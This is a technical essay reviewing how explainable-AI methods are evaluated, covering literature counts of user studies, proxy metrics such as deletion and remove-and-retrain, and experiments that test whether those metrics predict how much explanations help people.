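Keane and colleagues surveyed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations and examined what their user studies tested. Of these papers, 36 (31%) had a user study. Many of the studies tested whether counterfactuals in general are better than no explanation, so they show little about any one method. Only 25 of the 100 papers that introduced a method tested it with people, and only seven compared it with another method in a user study. A bank choosing between two counterfactual methods would need a study that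 compares them.

Their abstract gives another figure: "only 21% of these methods have been user tested". That appears to be the 25 papers divided by all 117. Dividing by the 100 papers that introduced a method gives 25%.

### Cancer imaging reverses the usual pattern

At the leading AI conferences, computed scores are much more common than tests with people. The opposite is true of research on cancer scans. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 and recorded how researchers had validated their explanations:

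- 104 studies (28%) relied on checks by experts or users
- 74 (20%) mixed several approaches, usually expert feedback and something else
- 10 (2.7%) relied on quantitative metrics
- 8 (2.2%) compared the explanations with clinical or biological knowledge
- 178 (48%) reported no validation.

These categories overlap slightly. If all the mixed studies consulted experts, nearly half of the 371 studies did so.

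Easy access to doctors is a likely reason. Half of the studies used at least some non-public data, often from hospitals, and researchers who get scans from a hospital can usually find a radiologist there. Fotopoulos and colleagues also used a broad definition, counting interviews, surveys and usability tests even when the original researchers had not called them validation of the explanations.

Most of the expert checks tested plausibility, meaning whether an explanation matched the way clinicians reason. A heat map that highlights the tumour would pass even if the model had relied on a mark left by one hospital's scanner, or if the map didn't help radiologists find more cancers.

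The few studies with metrics are no stronger. Most of their metrics, such as the area under the curve, measure how well the model separates groups of patients, not how good its explanations are. Researchers in cancer imaging consult experts more often than those at AI conferences, but they have not necessarily produced better evidence that explanations help.

### The counts side by side

Each share in the table below depends on the field or venue, the search keywords, which papers are in the denominator, what counts as an evaluation, and whether anyone read the full texts.

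| Count | Denominator | What counted as an evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, 2017 | 14 research papers from a workshop's reading list | Experiments with people | 29% |
| Adadi and Berrada, 2018 | 381 papers on explainable AI | Later accounts disagree | 5% |
| Anjomshoae and colleagues, 2019 | 62 papers on agents and robots | At least an informal user study, according to the 2024 overview | 59% or more |
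| Nunes and Jannach, 2020 | 190 papers on techniques and tools for advice-giving systems | Anything beyond a toy example | 21% |
| Keane and colleagues, 2021 | 100 papers introducing counterfactual methods | A user study of the paper's own method | 25% |
| Wells and Bednarz, 2021 | 25 studies on reinforcement learning | User testing, according to Suh and colleagues | 32% |
| Mainali and Weber, 2023 | 187 applied papers citing SHAP or LIME | Any experiment on the explanations | 19% |
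| Suh and colleagues, 2025 | 18,254 papers with explainability terms | A human evaluation, if the title or abstract matched the search | 0.7% |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues, 2026 | 371 studies on cancer imaging | Checks by experts or users, excluding mixed approaches | 28% |

Search keywords can change the published figure by favouring papers from a particular kind of researcher. Mainali and Weber included only papers that referred to SHAP or LIME, which are popular partly because they are easy to run from a ready-made software library. This probably favoured researchers who wanted an explanation with little extra work, and they may be less likely than others to test one.

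Reviewers who read full texts find user studies that the abstracts leave out, which raises the numerator, and exclude papers that don't belong in the denominator. At this stage, two teams excluded about a third of the papers that had passed their first screening. Mainali and Weber excluded 94 of 281, including 34 that mentioned explainability but used no explanation method, and Fotopoulos and colleagues excluded 194 of 565.

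If a third of the papers in Suh and colleagues' set of 18,254 also didn't belong there, removing them would raise the share only from 0.7% to about 1.1%. User studies that the search missed could raise it by several times as much.

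## What do papers measure when they do not involve people?

Papers without a user study usually rely on anecdotal evidence (a few example explanations that look reasonable), proxy metrics, or both. Proxy metrics are more systematic, but each one depends on an assumption about the model, the data or the reader, and its scores are misleading when that assumption is false.

### Why good-looking examples are weak evidence

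Looking at a strange explanation doesn't show whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. Nauta and colleagues give the well-known example of a model that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A faithful heat map of that model highlights the snow, but an unfaithful map of a much better model could look exactly the same.

Explanations that look good have the same problem, because two faults can cancel each other out. The table uses the husky example and is adapted from a diagram in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of proxy metrics by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026).

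| | Faithful method | Unfaithful method |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the animal | The map highlights the animal, and the viewer rightly approves | The map might highlight the snow, and the viewer distrusts a good model |
| Model uses the snow | The map highlights the snow, and the viewer can't tell whether to blame the model or the method | The map might highlight the animal, and the viewer trusts a bad model |

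Only in the top-left case does judging by looks reliably lead to the right conclusion.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that a saliency map can look convincing but reveal little about the model. They compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in a photograph. Several of the maps looked strikingly similar to the outlines, although an edge detector uses no model or training data. A viewer who expects an explanation can easily mistake the outline of a bird for the reason the model classified the photograph as a bird.

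Researchers also choose which examples to print. They could show three convincing loan charts and leave out hundreds of odd ones.

### Twelve properties of an explanation

Nauta and colleagues divide explanation quality into twelve properties, arguing that it is not a single property that a method either has or lacks. They group the twelve by whether each mainly concerns the explanation's content, its presentation or its user.

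| Group | Property | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Does the explanation match what the model does? |
| | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? |
| | Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? |
| | Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? |
| | Contrastivity | Does it separate this outcome from other outcomes? |
| | Covariate complexity | Can people understand the features it uses? |
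| Presentation | Compactness | How long is it? |
| | Composition | Are its format and organisation clear? |
| | Confidence | Does it include a measure of certainty? |
| User | Context | Is it relevant to this user's needs? |
| | Coherence | Does it fit what people already know and believe? |
| | Controllability | Can the user adjust or correct it? |

Of the roughly 181 method papers with a quantitative evaluation, 73 measured only one of the twelve properties, and most measured one or two. The single property was often coherence, also called plausibility. Researchers can compute a coherence score for thousands of explanations, which guards against hand-picked examples. But the score only measures whether explanations look right, so it can't distinguish the good model from the bad one in the husky example.

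### Deleting features in order

To test whether a feature attribution is faithful, researchers often remove the features it ranks highest and watch the model's output. In Nauta and colleagues' catalogue, more papers use this test, called incremental deletion, than any other test of correctness. It has four steps:

1. Rank the features from most to least important, according to the explanation.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, such as the average, and record the model's output.
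3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Plot the outputs and calculate the area under the curve.

With *n* features and outputs p₀ to pₙ, the area is:

area = (1/n) × [(p₀ + pₙ)/2 + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ₋₁]

In this invented example, the loan model uses four features to estimate an applicant's risk of default at 0.90. Explanations A and B rank those features differently, and a researcher deletes them in the order each explanation gives.

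| Features removed | Output under A | Output under B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For A, the area is ¼ × (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.20) = 0.375. For B, it is ¼ × (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.30) = 0.55. A does better because removing the most important features first should lower the output quickly, giving a smaller area. Both columns start and end at the same values because the model and the four features are the same. Nauta and colleagues also recommend comparing the results with random rankings. If random rankings averaged 0.45 here, B would be worse than random.

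A's lower score supports only the claim that A puts these features in a better order for this model and these replacement values. It does not show that a loan officer would catch more bad loans with A. If the model's 0.90 is wrong, A gives a better account of a mistake and might even lead her to accept it. The score also leaves out most of what she sees. It depends only on the order of the features, so a chart whose first bar is ten times as long as the second gets the same score as one whose first two bars are nearly equal.

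A variant called single deletion takes the sizes of the attribution scores into account. The researcher removes one feature at a time, restores it before removing the next, and checks whether the changes in the model's output are proportional to the scores.

Both tests rely on the model responding to a replaced value as if the information were missing. But replacement can create inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a researcher resets an applicant's income but leaves her debt-to-income ratio unchanged, the two figures may contradict each other, and that contradiction may change the model's output.

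In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, which was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images must therefore have kept most of the useful information, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen images like them.

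Researchers have replaced the removed parts of the input with zeros, averages, random noise, blurred values and values from other examples. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that this choice can change the results significantly. Some teams use a generative model to fill the gap realistically, but the shape of the gap, such as the outline of a dog cut from a photograph, can still reveal the answer.

Redundant features cause a different error. If two features carry the same information, the model may use both yet give almost the same output when the test removes one. The test would then wrongly suggest that the removed feature didn't matter.

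### Retraining the model after each deletion

Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem of unfamiliar inputs by retraining the model, a procedure they call remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They used an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. They then trained five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset and averaged their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop in accuracy meant a better ranking.

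The first test of the procedure used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried any information, and the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held up until 75% of the features were gone and only the four informative ones were left.

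On three large image datasets, several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking. These included integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel as the image brightens from black to its original form. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that, after retraining, the network being tested is no longer the one that the attribution method explained. Suppose a loan model relies most on the debt-to-income ratio, and an explanation correctly ranks that feature first. If the feature is removed, a retrained model might learn to use credit-card balances instead and predict defaults almost as well. The small drop in accuracy would count against the explanation, even though it was right about the original model.

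Later work found that smooth, blurry maps also tend to score well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced an attribution method that scored slightly below two methods with smoother maps. When the researchers smoothed their maps, the scores became similar. Smoothing adds no information about the model, so it is hard to interpret the improvement as greater faithfulness. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD.

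Cost is another obstacle. To compare 18 attribution methods and variants, Hooker and colleagues had to train well over a thousand networks.

### Reproducing the model's output

The **preservation check** tests whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the model's decision. The researcher keeps the features that the explanation marks as important, resets all the others to typical values, and runs the model again. The score is the share of cases in which the decision stays the same. If an explanation of a loan refusal marks two of the 21 LendingClub features, the model should still refuse the applicant after the other 19 are reset. In the opposite test, the deletion check, the researcher resets only the marked features and expects the decision to change.

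Both checks feed the model altered inputs, so they share the problem of unfamiliar data. An explanation that marks all 21 features will always pass the preservation check, so a good score means little unless the paper also reports how many features each explanation marks.

**Surrogate fidelity** applies to a different kind of explanation. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that someone trains to copy the outputs of a complex one and then presents as its explanation. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree:

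fidelity = number of inputs with matching outputs / number of inputs

A surrogate can match a model's outputs without sharing its reasons, although the usual assumption is that matching outputs imply matching reasons. Suppose a model refuses applicants whose credit cards are close to their limits, and nearly all of those applicants also have high debt-to-income ratios. A decision tree that uses only the ratio would match almost every decision and give the wrong reason for each refusal. Nauta and colleagues cite a proof that, for any classifier, one can build another that gives the same outputs on all the data but has arbitrarily different explanation maps.

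High fidelity can also be trivial. If the model approves 85% of applicants, a "tree" that approves everyone has a fidelity of 85%.

Some papers instead compare the accuracy of the model and the surrogate, which is an even weaker test. A loan model and a tree that are both 90% accurate could disagree on up to 20% of applicants, because they may be wrong about different people. Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness in general, so the word can refer to a match in outputs or in reasoning.

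### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that replaces a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time. They made a saliency map for the trained network, randomised its top layer, the one nearest the output, and made a new map. They then repeated this with the next layer down, and continued until no learned weights were left. At each stage, they measured how similar the new map was to the original.

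When the model's weights were randomized, maps from two popular methods, simple gradients and GradCAM, changed as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the two guided methods can't help anyone debug a model, since a debugging tool has to give different results for a working model and a broken one.

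A companion test randomises the data. The researchers shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. In their example, where the labels are diagnoses for CT scans, an explanation that stays the same after the shuffle cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

The result can depend on how researchers measure the similarity between maps. Integrated gradients gives each pixel a positive or negative score. When Adebayo and colleagues took the signs into account, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. But the maps remained similar when they ignored the signs, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph.

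The result of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation had failed an earlier version of the test but passed this one. It highlighted the right object for the trained model and produced a visibly different map for the random one, so its earlier failure was partly due to the images used.

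Passing the randomisation test shows only that a method's maps depend on the model's weights. A method that used the weights to seed a random-number generator and displayed the output as a heat map would pass, because its maps would change completely after randomisation, but it would explain nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps. It takes low similarity after randomisation to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

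### Stability and size

*Stability* measures continuity, the property of giving similar explanations for similar inputs. A researcher changes an input slightly and compares the explanations before and after. One version divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and reports the worst case among nearby inputs:

instability = largest value of (distance between explanations / distance between inputs)

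If an applicant's income rises by $50, for instance, her chart should hardly change, provided the model treats the two inputs in nearly the same way. If the extra $50 takes her past a sharp cut-off in the model, a faithful explanation should change. Researchers can avoid counting that change as a fault by first checking that the output has stayed the same.

A useless explanation can easily get a perfect score. If a bank gave every applicant the same chart, its explanations would be completely stable. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly point out that a method that reports the same concept for every input would be stable, consistent and short, but probably wrong.

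*Explanation size* is usually a simple count of features, rules, tree branches or words, on the assumption that people find shorter explanations easier to understand. For attributions that give every feature some score, researchers can count the features above a threshold, though a different threshold may produce a different winner. Entropy avoids the threshold:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is feature *i*'s share of the total attribution, ignoring plus and minus signs. A chart that divides the attribution equally between two features has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that divides it equally among eight has 3 bits. Neither entropy nor a simple count can show whether a short explanation left out the reason that mattered.

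The size of a counterfactual is how much of the input has to change, and which explanation is smallest can depend on how that change is measured. Cutting an applicant's card debt by $4,000 changes one feature. Cutting it by $1,000 and raising her income by $1,000 changes two features, but by only $2,000 in total. Which is easier depends on the applicant, so some researchers weight each feature by how hard it is to change and rule out impossible changes, such as becoming younger.

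### Comparing an explanation with a known answer

Many papers compare explanations with what people consider the right answer. Annotators might draw a box around the animal in each photograph, or write a sentence giving the reason for each label. For images, a common score is intersection over union:

IoU = area in both the box and the highlighted region / area in either

Suppose the annotator's box covers 40 squares of a grid and the explanation highlights 30 squares, 20 of them inside the box. Together they cover 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 squares, so the score is 20/50, or 0.4. For written explanations, researchers use scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases shared with the human version.

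Comparing a map with the annotators' box tests plausibility. It would test faithfulness only if the model relied on the same evidence as the annotators. The husky model relies on snow, so a faithful map would highlight the snow outside the box and score close to zero. A map that always highlights the centre of the picture can score well, because photographers tend to put the subject there.

Other papers check an explanation method against a second one, often SHAP, whose output they treat as correct. High agreement could mean that both methods are right or that they share an error.

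Synthetic data provides a better answer key because researchers decide in advance what determines the label. In one experiment that Nauta and colleagues describe, only colour distinguished the classes of artificial flowers, so the researchers could check whether the heat maps highlighted the coloured area. For lending, researchers might invent 10,000 borrowers who default exactly when their debt-to-income ratio is above 40%. That ratio should then have by far the longest bar in a faithful chart.

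The test works only if the model has learned the intended rule. Nauta and colleagues advise checking that the model is almost perfectly accurate, but even then it may have learned a different rule. If the invented borrowers with high ratios also had high card balances, the model could predict every default from the balances. A chart that faithfully showed this would then score lower.

Researchers can remove this doubt by testing the method on a transparent model, such as a scoring sheet whose rules anyone can read, so that they know the correct explanation for certain. But success on a scoring sheet or a one-rule dataset is limited evidence that the method will work on a neural network that combines hundreds of features.

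### What the 2026 catalogue adds

Nauta and colleagues list 29 kinds of metric that need no user study, drawn from papers published up to 2020. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed work found up to January 2025 and sorted more than 400 metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. They looked for papers that proposed a new metric or variant, so their counts reflect how many metrics researchers have proposed in each group, not how often those metrics are used. The table shows the six largest groups, followed by three smaller ones that correspond to tests described above.

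| Kind of metric | Publications proposing a version | Main property |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with annotated or synthetic data | 119 | Plausibility and faithfulness |
| Changing the features that the explanation picks out | 75 | Faithfulness |
| Explanation size | 51 | Brevity |
| Agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the model's | 34 | Faithfulness |
| Time needed to compute the explanation | 34 | Efficiency |
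| Size of the change in a counterfactual | 25 | Brevity and plausibility |
| Stability for similar inputs | 19 | Continuity |
| Retraining after removal | 10 | Faithfulness |
| Randomising the model's weights | 5 | Faithfulness |

The largest group combines two different tests. Agreement with human annotations mostly measures plausibility, while agreement with a rule planted in synthetic data can measure faithfulness. When a paper reports only "ground-truth accuracy", readers have to check where the ground truth came from to know which test was used.

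Faithfulness is the main or joint aim of 18 of the 41 groups of metrics and a partial aim of three more, but there is no accepted way to measure it. Thirteen of the groups use only the explanation and the original input, not the model being explained. These metrics can measure an explanation's length or how realistic a counterfactual is, but they do little to detect explanations that misdescribe the model.

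Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest using several complementary metrics and comparing the scores with those of random or very simple explanations, so that each score at least has a reference point.

Some explanation methods also optimise the quantity that a paper later reports as a result. Many counterfactual methods search for the smallest change that reverses a decision, so a good score for small changes mainly shows that the search worked. The review links this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

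The metrics are also unevenly spread across types of explanation. The reviewers judged that 25 of the metric groups suit feature attribution, but they found published uses with natural-language explanations for only two. They think 15 others could be adapted to natural-language explanations, though nobody has yet validated those adaptations.

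## Do proxy metrics predict whether an explanation helps people?

Proxy metrics do not yet reliably predict whether an explanation helps people. Experiments show that people predict a model's behavior less well when its explanations are badly wrong, so faithfulness matters. But when researchers compare real explanation methods, the one that scores best on proxy metrics does not necessarily help people most.

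A researcher who tests a method only with proxy metrics, yet claims that it helps people, is assuming that better scores mean more help. For the bank's chart, that assumption has three parts:

1. A chart with a better score describes the loan model more accurately.
2. A more accurate chart makes the loan officer better at predicting the model.
3. An officer who can predict the model makes better lending decisions.

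A bank could test the deletion score as a proxy by computing it for ten explanation methods and randomly assigning loan officers to the methods. If the score is a good proxy, officers who get better-scoring explanations should lose the bank less money. Three methods would be too few, because they can be ranked in only six ways, so a worthless metric would match the ranking by officers' results one time in six by chance.

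Even with ten methods, the charts would differ in length, layout and colour as well as accuracy. To find out whether accuracy itself helps, researchers have to vary only the accuracy.

### Making explanations wrong by a known amount

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 200 graduates recruited through Prolific. Participants looked at line charts and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. The researchers made each line by adding one bump (for A) or one dip (for B) to a random wiggle. The wiggle already had bumps and dips of a similar size, so participants needed a heat map to find the added one.

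The researchers simulated the AI by choosing the labels and drawing the heat maps themselves, so they knew where each highlight belonged. One group of participants saw the highlights in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers moved the highlight sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the important part. Everyone practised on 20 charts, seeing the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

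| Correctness of the heat map | Average score | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Scores were 14.6 points lower at 70% correctness and 16.5 points lower at 55% than with fully correct heat maps. These differences are large, at about 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations. Only the position of the highlight varied, so this is good evidence for the second part of the assumption, at least when the errors are large.

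The result for smaller errors was inconclusive. Scores at 85% correctness were 6.6 points lower than at 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. If the true difference is 6.6 points, the study would have needed about 125 people in each group, rather than 51, for an 80% chance of detecting it. Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by this much, so the uncertainty affects comparisons between them.

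Scores hardly changed between 70% and 55% correctness, and Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere above 70%. I think a simpler explanation is that scores had almost no room to fall, because people in the 70% group were already within five points of guessing. Above 70%, scores fell by 6.6 points for the first 15-point loss of correctness and by 8.1 points for the second, which fits a steady decline about as well as a threshold.

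Participants who saw fully correct heat maps still had to work out how to use them. With these maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 answers right, while many others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could say what rule the AI was using. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%.

The experiment had no group without a heat map, so it can't show whether the worst maps misled people or just gave them no useful information. Real explanations can also have other kinds of errors, such as small ones scattered across the whole chart. Baer and colleagues knew how correct each heat map was, but someone evaluating a real method has to estimate that with a metric. So their experiment doesn't test the first part of the assumption, that a better score means a more accurate explanation.

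### Comparing three real kinds of saliency map

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) used real methods and metrics in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, the preprint of a study that *Computers in Human Behavior* published in 2026. They analysed results from 166 graduates in information technology, about half of whom had never used a saliency map.

Each participant saw maps from one of three methods: GradCAM, guided backpropagation or LIME, which hides parts of an image and records how the model's output changes. The model was ResNet-50, and the photographs covered 12 ImageNet object classes. For each class, participants studied three photographs with their maps and estimated how often the model recognised that kind of object. They then predicted whether it would classify each of six other photographs correctly.

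The table compares the participants' results with three of the seven metrics the researchers computed. Insertion is the reverse of deletion. It starts with a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first.

| Measure | Better if | GradCAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating the model's accuracy | Lower | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
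| Wrong predictions about single photographs | Lower | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction with the explanations, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the highlighting inside the object's box | Higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

People estimated the model's accuracy best with GradCAM, by a small but statistically significant margin. They also made better predictions about single photographs with GradCAM than with LIME, though GradCAM's lead over guided backpropagation could be due to chance. Yet guided backpropagation had the best score on four of the seven metrics. Deletion and insertion are both supposed to measure faithfulness, but guided backpropagation came first on one and last on the other.

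None of the maps helped much, and they may not have helped at all, since nobody did the task without them for comparison. ResNet-50 classifies about three-quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the test photographs were typical, a participant who always answered "correct" would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. The actual participants were wrong 37% to 40% of the time.

The way the researchers displayed the maps could also explain GradCAM's lead. They laid GradCAM's colours over the original photograph, showed only a faint photograph behind LIME's maps, and put nothing behind the maps from guided backpropagation. They tried to compensate by showing every group the original photograph just above the map. If the overlay did help, the study shows less about faithfulness, but it also points to a limit of the metrics, which score only the numbers behind a map and not how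 the map looks to a person.

### Does a better score go with a better result within one method?

Kares and colleagues also checked whether, within each method, people did better on the classes whose maps had better scores. They ran 21 tests, one for each combination of metric and method. Twelve were statistically significant, but by their count, better scores went with worse estimates in seven of those.

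Two of those seven results probably support the metrics. Both involve sparseness, a measure of how concentrated a map is. The preprint treats lower sparseness as better, but in Quantus, the software library the researchers used, a *higher* number means a more concentrated map. The preprint's own results are consistent with a reversed scale, because its two measures of concentration rank the three methods in exactly opposite orders. If the scale were corrected, seven of the twelve significant results would support the metrics and five would count against them. Guided backpropagation would also lead on five metrics instead of four, which would widen the gap between the metrics and the participants' results.

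I would not rely much on either count. Everyone judged the same 12 classes, so each test has only 12 different values of the metric, however many people took part. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes. If people tended to guess 70% whatever they saw, they would seem to understand any class on which the model was about 70% accurate, and a metric could appear to predict their success by coincidence.

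The share of highlighting inside the object's box was one of the two most promising metrics, along with deletion. For GradCAM and guided backpropagation, people made better estimates on classes where more of the highlighting fell inside the box. But GradCAM scored lowest on average of the three methods, even though people did best with it, so a developer who used this metric to choose a method would have rejected the most helpful one.

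### Why the task changes the answer

Earlier experiments with images also found little connection between metrics and performance. According to Baer and colleagues, a 2021 study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found no relationship between metric scores and how well people and an AI classified images together. Participants often succeeded even when the heat map highlighted the wrong place, probably because they could recognise the object themselves. Biessmann and Refiano similarly found in 2021, using image-labelling tasks with crowdworkers, that automated metrics did not reflect how useful the explanations were.

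In 2022, Colin, Fel and colleagues used forward simulation, which depends less on recognising the object. Participants studied saliency maps alongside the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new images. Baer and colleagues report that faithfulness scores still had no clear link to correct predictions, and that on some datasets participants made worse predictions with the more faithful maps. They suggest that these maps may also have been more complicated.

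These results are compatible with the line-chart experiment. Baer and colleagues created large differences in correctness and removed every other clue. The image studies compared existing methods, whose scores were often close together and whose maps also differed in appearance. A small benefit from faithfulness could easily go unnoticed in the image studies.

Plainly wrong explanations can make people less accurate even in image tasks. In a 2024 experiment by Morrison and colleagues, people identified birds with help from an AI, and wrong explanations lowered their accuracy, especially if they were not bird experts. But those explanations contradicted what was in the picture, so they may have misinformed people about the birds or changed how much they trusted the AI. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of misdescribing the model.

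Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that the maps helped less often when the task was about the image than when it was about the AI. A metric that predicts how well people spot a model's mistakes may therefore be a poor predictor of how well they read a scan.

A loan officer is somewhere between these cases. She can't see default in a table of figures as easily as a dog in a photograph, but she knows more about borrowers than Baer's participants knew about random lines. Her experience might keep a poor chart from misleading her, or it might make a plausible but wrong one more convincing. I know of no experiment that varies the correctness of explanations shown to people with that kind of expertise.

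Even if a metric predicted success at forward simulation, the third part of the assumption would still need testing, because an officer could learn exactly how the loan model behaves and still not know when to overrule it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested this part in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (2020). They compared a task in which people predicted an AI's decision with one in which they made the decision themselves, with the AI's help. Results on the prediction task did not predict results on the decision-making task.

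### Asking people whether an explanation helped

Ratings are easier to collect than performance data, but they are a poor guide to how well the raters perform, even though ratings, unlike computed metrics, come from people.

In the line-chart experiment, 37% of the people who saw the worst heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they did little better than guessing. With all four groups combined, the correlations between ratings and scores were no higher than 0.24. They were 0.28 to 0.43 among people who saw fully correct maps, but mostly around zero in the other groups. Ratings were least informative when the explanations were faulty, which is when researchers most need a warning. Kares and colleagues found no significant differences in trust or satisfaction between their three methods, even though people performed better with one of them.

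In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), online workers solved chess puzzles with a computer adviser that recommended a move after each mistake. One group got no explanations, a second got empty placebo explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got informative ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three groups then solved new puzzles without help.

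The researchers scored each puzzle on speed and number of moves:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

Someone who needed two moves and 40 seconds would score 1/√80, or about 0.11. The average score on the new puzzles was 0.129 after informative explanations and 0.102 after placebos, a statistically significant difference. But the two groups gave similar ratings for satisfaction and for how well the adviser explained its moves, so ratings alone would not have shown the difference in learning.

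Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at the new puzzles because people did not finish, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. Many of those attempts were failures, so leaving them out could have changed the comparison. The informative explanations also did not do significantly better than no explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves to teach chess tactics, so although the study shows that ratings can miss what people have learned, it doesn't test any method for explaining a model.

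### Replacing the participants with software

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the user with a separate algorithm, trained to do the user's task using the same information a person would have. For the loan chart, the algorithm might receive thousands of applications with their charts and learn to predict the model's output. If it does no better with the chart than without it, the chart probably adds nothing that would help a person with that task.

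Chen and colleagues checked their simulated users against crowdworkers on three kinds of task: forward simulation, finding faults in a model, and reasoning about how changing the input would affect the output. The simulations identified which explanations would help people. This check is more relevant than one against ratings because it compares the simulated users' performance with people's performance. The researchers recommend the simulations for choosing which explanations to include in a user study, not as a replacement for one.

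The main risk is that an algorithm can use information that people can't. In Baer's experiment, even the worst heat maps still covered about half of the important bump or dip. With enough examples, an algorithm could probably have learned to look slightly to either side of the highlight, but people, who had 20 practice charts, mostly failed to do so. A poor result from a simulated user is therefore more informative than a good one, because it suggests that the useful information isn't there, while a good result doesn't show that people will find it.

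Language models don't need to be trained for each task. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and "actionability" (how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step). The model played a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user, and produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings.

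To check the model's ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to rate six explanations of one prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave. Their main comparison used the four text-only explanations. For each explanation and quality, they paired the average human rating with the average model rating. The correlation across the 32 pairs was 0.69.

That figure overstates how well the language model can pick out the better explanation. If people and GPT-5.4 both gave every explanation high marks for clarity and low marks for actionability, the correlation across all 32 pairs would be high even if they disagreed completely about which explanation was clearest. Agreement within each quality is more relevant, and it ranged from perfect for simplicity to almost completely reversed (a correlation of −0.89) for actionability, the quality closest to usefulness. With only four explanations,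 none of these figures is reliable, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call the differences between qualities exploratory.

Another problem is that GPT-5.4 rated faithfulness without being able to test the model being explained. It saw the explanation and a description of the prediction. The description named the explanation method, so GPT-5.4 could have relied on the method's reputation. Its faithfulness ratings depended heavily on the method, with SHAP rated highest, and had almost no correlation with a deletion-style metric. They correlated strongly with stability, but the researchers note that this may be because SHAP was generally more stable than LIME.

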